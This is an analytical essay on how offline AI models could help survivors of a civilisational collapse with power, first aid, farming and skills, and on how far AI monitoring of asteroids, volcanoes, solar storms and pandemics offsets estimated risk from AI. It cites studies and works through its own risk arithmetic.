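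Most people who want an offline model are probably preparing for a shorter emergency than the collapse of civilisation. In Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet*, a former paramedic whose home town was almost destroyed by Hurricane Katrina recommends carrying one in an emergency bag. After a hurricane, the model would need to work for only a few days before help arrived.

### Power and spare parts

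Project NOMAD's *Recommended Hardware* gives enough figures to estimate what a village would need. One computer the project has tested, a small desktop called the Minisforum UM890 Pro, generates 12.3 tokens a second with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. At that speed, a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens would take a little over half a minute. NOMAD says that small computers of this kind draw between 15 and 65 watts.

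If the village ran the computer at its full 65 watts for four hours a day, it would use 260 watt-hours and could get more than 400 answers. A 100-watt solar panel, which covers about half a square metre, would produce 400 watt-hours from the equivalent of four hours of full sun. If the battery and wiring wasted 30% of that, 280 watt-hours would reach the computer, which is just enough. After a nuclear war, smoke might block three-quarters of the sunlight. The village would then need four panels, or it could limit the computer to one hour a day and ask only its most important questions.

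Power is therefore a smaller problem than wear. Solar panels often carry 25-year guarantees and lose output slowly, but rechargeable batteries may last only 5 to 15 years. A fan, a storage drive or a power supply might fail sooner. AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years for AI processors comes from machines that run under heavy load all day in data centres, so a computer that runs for four hours a day might last longer.

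If each computer had a 10% chance of failing beyond repair each year (an invented figure), a region that started with 100 would have about 35 after ten years, 12 after 20 and probably none after 50. Survivors could delay this by taking parts from abandoned machines. There are billions of phones, so Rodriguez's 800,000 survivors would inherit thousands each. But many would be locked, and the company servers that could reactivate them would be gone. Very few would already contain a model, although a single working copy could supply a whole town by cable.

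A model could thus last through the years when survivors were most likely to starve or die of disease, but not until their descendants rebuilt industry. It would mainly affect *x*, the chance that nobody survives. It could help with recovery only if people wrote down or printed its best advice while the machines still worked.

### First aid

In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) tested whether a small model on a phone could write instructions that an untrained person could follow alone, which is closer to a real emergency than choosing from four options. They further trained Gemma 2B, an older open-weight model from Google, on first-aid questions and answers, then asked it about 41 emergencies. An answer that only told people to call emergency services could score no more than 2 out of 5, a sensible rule for a test of help after a collapse.

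| Version | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1.26 |
| With first-aid training | 2.34 |
| With first-aid training and retrieval | 2.51 |

Four leading AI models marked the answers without being told which version had written them. They also marked 45 planted answers and put every one in the right range. A medical professional who marked a sample gave similar scores. The training clearly helped, but the small gain from retrieval could have been due to chance. The retrieval library contained only the training examples, so it gave the model no new facts.

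Some of the mistakes could have killed someone. When asked about an arm that was still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure, the trained model recommended another 10 to 20 minutes of pressure, when the correct step was a tourniquet. It also told people to start CPR on a choking adult who was still conscious. Even for the best version, about 13% of the marks were a 0 or 1, meaning a judge thought the answer was wrong, dangerous or empty. No judge gave full marks to any of that version's answers. Asking the model to check its own answers for danger made almost no difference to its average score.

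Salvi and colleagues say the system isn't ready for emergencies. They think gaps in the training material may be one reason, since only five of its 4,441 training answers mentioned a tourniquet. The marking was also strict. It followed Australian and New Zealand guidelines, under which abdominal thrusts for choking count as dangerous, although many other countries teach them. The best phone models of late 2026 are much newer than Gemma 2B, so these scores probably understate what a phone can now do.

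Larger models have done better. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (2025), West, Edwards and colleagues tested two models, already about a year old, on five emergencies, including a drowning and a case of frostbite. Both models correctly identified every problem and how urgent it was. They scored 1.9 to 2 out of 2 for the safety of their advice, but 1.3 and 1.5 for its completeness. Earlier systems did worse. The review *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a test in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave wrong advice about heart attacks in 25% of its answers for users in the Gambia and the United States, and in 45% for users in India.

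The models West and colleagues tested ran in data centres. An open-weight model on a good laptop in 2026 may well match them, but somebody would need to test it on first aid before survivors relied on it. Until then, a short printed manual is the safer choice for common emergencies. A model would be more useful for problems the manual left out.

### Farming and foraging

Bad farming advice can do its harm months later, when a crop fails. The non-profit organisation Digital Green runs Farmer.Chat, an advice service for small farmers in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Its staff measured how many of the facts that experts considered necessary appeared in a model's answers to farmers in Bihar, India. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini included 26.2% of these facts, and 50.3% after further training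 on facts that experts had checked.

Agronomists gave a more favourable verdict in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), rating the answers of several models very highly and seeing no clear difference between them. The two results may not conflict. A sensible, well-written answer can leave out how much to apply or when, and an expert who already knows these details may not notice the gap, though a beginner would need them.

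Neither study covered farming after a collapse. One fact Digital Green wanted its model to provide is that rice needs 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting. That advice is useful only while factories are making urea. Survivors would need to know how to fertilise soil with manure and beans, which seeds they could save, and what would grow in a colder climate. The right answers would also vary by place. Singh and colleagues note that advice on rice pests in Bihar differs substantially from advice in western Kenya.

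Foragers would want to photograph a plant or mushroom and ask whether it is edible. Some image models do this well in tests, and *Artificial Intelligence in Edible Mushroom Cultivation, Breeding, and Classification* cites one that identified wild mushrooms with over 92% accuracy. But *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, concludes that phone apps are still too inaccurate for safe use, and the French health agency ANSES warns people not to eat mushrooms that only an app has identified.

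Even a rare mistake matters if people take the risk often enough. Suppose one in every hundred identifications wrongly labelled a deadly mushroom as edible. Someone who relied on 100 identifications would then have a 63% chance of eating at least one deadly mushroom. Mushrooms contain few calories, so hungry people would do better to avoid them.

Snakes are an easier case. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* describes a 2022 model, trained on 386,006 photographs, that identified the correct species 96% of the time. Such a model could stop people from panicking over a harmless bite, but it would help much less with a venomous one, because the antivenom would soon run out.

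Tests of AI advice on repairing pumps, engines or tools without new parts seem much rarer. This is a serious gap, because broken machinery would be one of the survivors' most common problems.

### Learning practical work from text

Good answers help only if people can carry them out. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial of whether AI makes dangerous biology easier for beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. The participants received training only in safety and how to use AI. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

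Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

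Other results suggest a modest benefit. On the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. The AI group also completed that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

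Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may learn some practical skills better by watching someone than by reading. They also think beginners may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next. People who used AI more did not do better on the cell task.

Everyone in the trial had the internet, so it measured only what AI adds to internet access. AI might help survivors much more in a village with no videos, no experts and few books. But it might also help them less, because the participants had working equipment, enough to eat and far larger models than a laptop can run.

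The models also date from June to August 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since then. Better models would make fewer mistakes and might be better at judging a user's photographs. But users would still need to see how an experienced person does the work, and stored instructional videos would be a cheap way to show them. At half a gigabyte an hour, a 1,000 GB drive would hold about 2,000 hours of video.

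### Recovery drills

A recovery drill would test survivors' chances more directly, by having volunteers try to restart a key technology with only the tools and knowledge survivors would have. People interested in recovery have proposed such drills since at least 2022. One proposal was to fill shipping containers with simple machines and instructions, test them on people with different levels of skill, and improve the contents until at least one attempt in ten succeeded. Nobody appears to have run a full drill, with or without AI. The survival-guide trial Rodriguez suggested would have been a small version of one.

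A useful first drill need not be expensive. Organisers could assign groups at random to an offline model, a shelf of books, both or neither, then ask them to make river water safe, repair a hand pump and grow a plot of potatoes. The drill would compare people who have only AI with people who have no help, which the laboratory trial did not do. It would also show whether people notice dangerous advice or follow it. The results would still overstate how well survivors would do, because volunteers can go home if they get hungry.

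### Losing skills by relying on AI

The best-known evidence that relying on AI erodes skill comes from four Polish clinics, where doctors had begun using AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. A few months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

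All 19 doctors were experienced, so the study suggests that even well-practised skills can weaken within months. But it compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so the patients may have differed or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. It also doesn't show whether the skill would have returned after a few weeks without AI. That matters for survivors because a surgeon who needed a month to recover their skills would be far more useful than one who had never learned them.

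Trials with learners can more easily separate cause from coincidence. Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots with almost 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one, but did 17% worse than them in a later exam that nobody could use a chatbot for. For another group, a version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm. In a 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar set of software tools. Those who could use AI averaged 50% in a test of what they had learned, and the others averaged 67%.

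AI can also teach very well. Kestin and colleagues found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class, and in less time. How much people learn from AI seems to depend on whether they use it to understand a task or to avoid doing it. Most everyday use is probably closer to avoidance, because people at work usually want the job done.

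None of these studies measured whether people could feed themselves, and most people in rich countries have few farming skills to lose. AI is more likely to weaken the specialised skills that a recovery would need. Rodriguez was reassured by the number of chemists with doctorates who would remain if 99% of humanity died. If future chemists, doctors and electricians train with AI from the start, the number of qualified survivors could overstate how many can work without it. That would lower *r*, the chance of recovery, more than it would raise *x*.

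### Farmers who use little AI

Subsistence farmers, who have the best chance of surviving a collapse, are also among the people who depend least on AI. The farming chatbot Farmer.Chat had answered more than 1.5 million questions by early 2026, or about one for every 330 of the world's more than 500 million small farmers. Other services exist, and many farmers ask a general chatbot, directly or through a relative, but most subsistence farmers almost certainly still learn from their families and neighbours. Official advisers are little help in many poor regions, where each one serves more than 1,000 farmers.

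A sudden loss of AI would hardly affect how these farmers grew food. Many would suffer far more from losing fertiliser, fuel and bought seed. As long as enough of them keep their land and tools, reliance on AI seems unlikely to turn a survivable collapse into extinction.

This could change over several decades. Organisations like Digital Green want to reach farmers who now have no expert help, and better advice would probably raise harvests and save lives in ordinary years. But if hundreds of millions of farmers came to ask a phone when to sow and what was eating their crops, their children might learn less about farming from them. The Turkish trial suggests that explaining the reasons for each piece of advice, instead of only giving instructions, could limit this loss. If the phone stopped working, farmers who knew why they had been planting late could still decide for themselves when to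 plant.

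## AI systems that watch for natural hazards, and how much risk they can remove

AI might help to prevent a collapse, as well as advise survivors on crops and wounds. Researchers use it to watch for the four kinds of natural event that could be large enough to bring down civilisation: asteroid or comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, extreme solar storms and pandemics. This monitoring lowers the risk only if people can act on a warning.

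Warnings can prevent many deaths from storms and floods. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Before Cyclone Amphan struck in 2020, the country moved more than two million people into shelters, and only a few dozen died there. AI can give people more time to move. Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that their AI model predicted extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system identified them on the day. But Bangladesh's evacuation also relied on the thousands of shelters it had built and the volunteers it had trained to bring people to them. No country has made comparable preparations for several years of failed harvests.

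### Asteroids and comets

Astronomers find asteroids by photographing the same patch of sky several times and looking for points that have moved. A few sightings on one night are not enough to determine an orbit, so a program scores how likely the object is to be a near-Earth one. Objects with high scores go on a public list for other telescopes to follow up. Of the roughly 6,000 candidates listed in 2024, only about 55% turned out to be near-Earth objects, and 11% were never confirmed either way. Vereš, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the discovery of near-Earth objects with machine-learning methods*, trained AI models on five years of candidates and tested them on those from 2024. Together with a simple filter, the models removed more than 80% of the false candidates. They also rejected 5.5% of the first sightings of real near-Earth objects, but most of these objects were recovered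 through later sightings, which reduced the final loss to about 1%.

That saves telescope time. Other AI systems search the photographs themselves. *Deep learning to improve the discovery of near-Earth asteroids* (2025) describes a network that looks for the streaks left by fast-moving objects in images from a Californian survey. Its developers had few real examples to train it on, so they added about 20,000 artificial streaks to real images. The paper reports that, in 303 images from June 2024, the network found 80% of the streaks that human scanners had flagged and almost 700 valid ones that they had not. Only 14 of its 963 detections were false. However, more than 80% of the streaks seemed to come from satellites. *Machine Learning Assisted NEO Discovery and Polarimetric Characterisation with Astronomical Surveys* (2026) mentions another search in which an estimated 44% of detections were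 real.

Better telescopes may matter more than better AI. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile found more than 11,000 new asteroids in a month and a half of observations, according to the University of Washington (2026). Only 33 were near-Earth objects, none of them a threat, but astronomers expect the observatory to find nearly 90,000 more. The university credits a large mirror, a powerful camera and new search software, which it does not describe as machine learning.

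The largest asteroids pose the main asteroid threat to human survival, and astronomers had found most of them before today's AI existed. They know of more than 880 near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, out of an estimated 934, according to the Bulgarian article *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди*. An asteroid of at least that size hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, an average chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a much lower figure from Toby Ord for the coming century, 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have calculated the paths of most of these asteroids and found none on course to hit. An AI that found every remaining large asteroid could remove at most that 1 in 120,000 risk.

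Surveys are less complete for smaller asteroids. ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* estimates that astronomers have found only about 30% of near-Earth asteroids between 100 and 300 metres wide. If one hit Earth, it would devastate a region but probably not the world. However, the researcher Seth Baum argues that any asteroid over 100 metres wide could have global consequences, because nobody knows how modern societies would react.

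Finding an asteroid is useful only if people can deflect it or get out of its way. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 160-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by 32 minutes. With enough time, even a small push like this could deflect a very large asteroid, according to Torbet (2026), in *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid*. A change in speed of one centimetre per second, for example, would move an asteroid roughly 3,000 km off course in ten years and 6,000 km, almost the Earth's radius, in twenty. (The real figures depend on the orbit.)

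Large asteroids are hard to deflect even with a long warning, because an asteroid twice as wide is eight times as heavy, while twice the warning only gives a push twice as long to act. The astronomer David Jewitt has pointed out that it would take 1,000 DARTs to shift an asteroid ten times as wide as Dimorphos by the same small amount. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about 10 km wide, which would make it some 240,000 times as heavy as Dimorphos. *Momentum transfer coefficient constraints for the 2024 PDC25 Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* (2025) therefore recommends crashing spacecraft into relatively small asteroids, given enough warning. Nuclear explosions are an alternative, but any sudden blow might break the asteroid into several dangerous pieces.

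Warning times also vary with size. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) simulated asteroids on course to hit the Earth and found that, of those it could detect, the observatory would find most only weeks to months before impact. That is long enough to evacuate a city but not to build and launch a spacecraft. Large asteroids would usually be detected much earlier.

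Comets from the outer solar system can arrive with less warning. Some leave trails of debris that cause meteor showers, so astronomers can use a shower to work out its comet's orbit. *How Meteor Showers Can Guide the Search for Long Period Comets* (2024) calculates that searching along such orbits could add about one year of warning for the smallest comets considered and more than 12 years for the largest.

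Astronomers also need instruments that AI can't replace. Radar observations in 2021 reduced the uncertainty about where the asteroid Apophis will be in 2029 from hundreds of kilometres to a few, and ruled out a collision in 2068. But of the two antennas that have tracked by far the most asteroids with radar, one collapsed in 2020 and the other was under maintenance in late 2026, according to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026).

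### Supervolcanoes

AI is good at picking faint earthquakes out of noisy recordings, and rising magma often causes earthquakes. In 2025 a team led by Bing Li of Western University in Canada used machine learning to search 15 years of recordings from Yellowstone, the American supervolcano. They identified more than 86,000 earthquakes, about ten times as many as earlier methods had. The fuller record helps geologists understand what is happening underground, but it is not an eruption forecast.

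AI has come closer to forecasting eruptions at smaller volcanoes. Dempsey and colleagues trained a model on earthquake data from Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption in 2019 killed 22 people. They reported in 2020 that the model could have warned of four out of five eruptions left out of its training data, including the 2019 eruption at least four hours ahead.

Forecasting a supereruption would be much harder. The last one was about 25,000 years ago, so no instrument has recorded the signs that come before one. A model trained on small eruptions might miss those signs, or might raise a false alarm whenever Yellowstone showed unrest. Taupō, the site of the last supereruption, is in New Zealand, which is also one of the most promising refuges from a nuclear winter.

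Even a perfect forecast would not stop the eruption. People could leave the surrounding region, but sulphur from the volcano would spread around the world and dim the sun, perhaps for several years. Governments could prepare by storing food and learning to grow crops in the cold, but this would take years. A few weeks' notice might save millions of people near the volcano while doing little for harvests elsewhere.

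Estimates of the average gap between eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from 17,000 to 1.1 million years. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, apparently did little harm to people in South Africa, who thrived before and after it. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause human extinction.

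### Solar storms

In 1989 a solar storm sent currents through the power grid in Quebec, Canada, and blacked out the province within about two minutes. A much stronger storm could do the same on several continents at once.

*Surya* (Roy, Schmude and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI model of the same name that NASA and IBM built to study the Sun. The model first learned to use two images of the Sun, taken an hour apart, to predict how it would look an hour later. The team then trained it to predict whether a strong flare would occur in the next 24 hours. They scored it by taking the share of periods with flares that it predicted and subtracting the share of periods without flares in which it raised a false alarm. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Surya scored 0.436, and the better of two older kinds of network scored 0.358. Together with the paper's other accuracy scores, this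 implies that Surya predicted about 46% of the periods with flares and raised false alarms in about 2% of those without.

Surya also predicted the speed of the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun, four days ahead. Its typical error was 76 km per second, compared with 89 for repeating the speed from 27 days earlier, when the same side of the Sun last faced Earth. Some models that also used recent measurements of the wind did better. Roy and colleagues describe their flare forecasts as a proof of concept, not a system ready for everyday use.

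Power companies also need more than a flare forecast, because the worst damage to grids comes from huge clouds of magnetised gas that often accompany flares. These clouds take from less than a day to about four days to reach the Earth. The harm a cloud does depends largely on the direction of its magnetic field, which spacecraft usually can't measure until the cloud is an hour or less away. American researchers have combined AI with a physical model of the Sun, work that Merket (2026) describes in *New research takes first step toward advance warnings of space weather* as a first step towards forecasts weeks ahead.

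Power companies can make better use of a warning than people living under volcanic clouds. They can postpone maintenance, reduce the load on vulnerable lines and, if necessary, switch off equipment before the storm damages it. They can also buy spare transformers years in advance, without a forecast. Better prediction could lower *p*, the chance of a collapse. It would barely affect *x*, the chance that nobody survives, because subsistence farmers would still have their land, their tools and an ordinary growing season.

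### Natural pandemics

Some AI systems scan news reports and travel data for signs of a new disease. The Canadian company BlueDot warned its clients about an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. But doctors in the city had already noticed it, and a mailing list run by human experts had sent out a report the night before. An earlier system, Google Flu Trends, estimated the spread of influenza from internet searches. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of the peak was about twice the actual level, partly because healthy people were also searching for flu.

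In 2025 a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University published PandemicLLM, a language model that predicts whether hospital admissions will rise or fall over the next one to three weeks. They tested it on past COVID-19 data from American states. Such forecasts could help hospitals prepare during an outbreak, but they would not show that an unfamiliar disease had started to spread.

During COVID-19, getting a vaccine ready took longer than detecting the virus. Scientists designed one of the main vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators in Europe and America did not authorise the first ones until December. Companies needed most of that time for trials and manufacturing. AI might help with both, though researchers would still have to give a vaccine to people and watch them for side effects.

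A few days' warning could still matter a great deal to islands and other isolated communities, which have to close themselves off before the disease arrives. So early detection could lower *x* for an exceptionally deadly disease, even if it didn't help people on the mainland. For natural diseases, *x* is probably tiny already. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could be the main cause of human extinction.

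### What human survival says about natural risk

Researchers can estimate an upper limit on the total extinction risk from nature without listing every hazard, because humans would probably not have lasted this long if their yearly chance of extinction had been high. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assume a constant yearly rate *μ*, so that the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). They then ask which values of *μ* would make humanity's survival so far very unlikely.

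| Start of the record | Length of the record | Yearly risk that would give a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long | Yearly risk that would give a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The first members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

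Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the record of the whole genus Homo is a fair guide to our own species, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000. The real risk could be far lower than these upper limits.

Survivorship bias weakens this evidence, since only survivors can study the record, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the record's length still matters. If species like ours typically died out within about 1,000 years, a few might by luck develop science first, but they would look back on a record of about 1,000 years, not 200,000. When the team allowed for survivorship bias in their simplest model, the limits rose by less than a factor of two.

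The bias would be much worse if even the luckiest species needed nearly 200,000 years to develop science. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible, partly because some Africans were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also compared their limits with the records of other species, which did not have to survive for us to study them. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even a high estimate of the mammal extinction rate gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year.

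The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. Early humans had no power grids to lose, so they would have noticed an extreme solar storm only as unusual lights in the sky. A nuclear-armed country might now mistake a small asteroid's explosion for an attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions Baum's similar warning that the record does not show how ancient hazards would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. But modern conditions would have to make natural disease, for example, at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious limit allows for it to carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction.

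### Natural risk compared with AI risk

Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the limits of 1 in 14,000, 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 a year add up to about 0.56%, 0.09% and 0.009%. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI over the same period was 0.38%. If they were roughly right about AI, the two lower limits suggest that it is more dangerous than nature, but the most cautious limit is too high to show this.

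The table uses direct estimates of natural risk to show how much of the risk from AI would be offset if AI somehow removed all natural risk. Ord's figures come from *The Precipice* and cover the next hundred years.

| Estimate | Natural risk | AI risk | Share of AI risk offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction, without disease | 0.0043% | 0.38% | 1 in 88 |
| Superforecasters, extinction, with natural disease | 0.0061% | 0.38% | 1 in 62 |
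| Superforecasters, death of at least 10% of humanity, with natural disease | 1.05% | 2.13% | About half |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.01% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

The totals that include disease are rough because they add medians from separate questions. Ord's comparison also covers more than extinction, since an existential catastrophe could leave people alive but without control of their future. If, for illustration, only a tenth of his AI risk were extinction risk and all of his natural risk were, the last row would be 1 in 100. All four rows also overstate how much AI could help, because no warning system could remove every natural risk.

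The third row is a strong reason to take natural hazards seriously. They rarely threaten to kill everyone, but they could still kill hundreds of millions of people or cause a collapse. Nearly all of the 1.05% comes from pandemics, so better asteroid surveys would hardly change it. If AI halved the chance of a natural pandemic that deadly, the reduction would offset nearly a quarter of the AI catastrophe risk that superforecasters estimate. No outbreak-detection system has yet been shown to reduce the chance by anything close to half.

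Protection from natural hazards would also last as long as people kept the systems running, whereas much of the danger from AI may come during the transition to superintelligence. At the rate the superforecasters' figures imply, natural hazards other than disease would take about 6,900 years to add as much extinction risk as AI adds by 2100. This is a minimum because it leaves out the further risk the superforecasters expected AI to add after 2100.

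Most of this protection doesn't require general AI. One of the models Vereš and colleagues tested is a set of 100 small decision trees. Surya has 366 million weights, less than a twentieth as many as the language model that Project NOMAD ran on a small desktop computer. Neither could plan a takeover, and people could keep using these systems without ever building a superintelligence. Only the extra protection that general AI would add should therefore count among its benefits. It might design better ways to deflect a large asteroid, or to produce food without sunlight. But some of today's delays come from a lack of money. Budget cuts have delayed the launch of NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will find asteroids approaching from the Sun's direction, until at least September 2027.

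General AI might do far more for survival by reducing the risks that people create. In a summary of its report on six global threats, RAND expects the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall over the next decade, but the danger from nuclear war and pandemics to rise. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, Kennedy's lower estimate would imply a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction from that crisis alone, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. With Luke Oman's highest guess of one in ten thousand, the risk would be 1 in 30,000, which is 29 times the lowest of their limits.

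How much risk AI could offset in this way depends on whose estimates one accepts. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century, so an AI that eliminated it would offset a third of the risk he assigns to AI. The superforecasters thought extinction from engineered germs far less likely. On their figures, eliminating the extinction risks from both engineered germs and nuclear war would offset about 22% of the risk from AI. But AI could also make both dangers worse. On Ord's figures, if AI raised the risk from engineered pandemics by 1% of its current level, it would add more than three times as much risk as it could remove by preventing every natural catastrophe.
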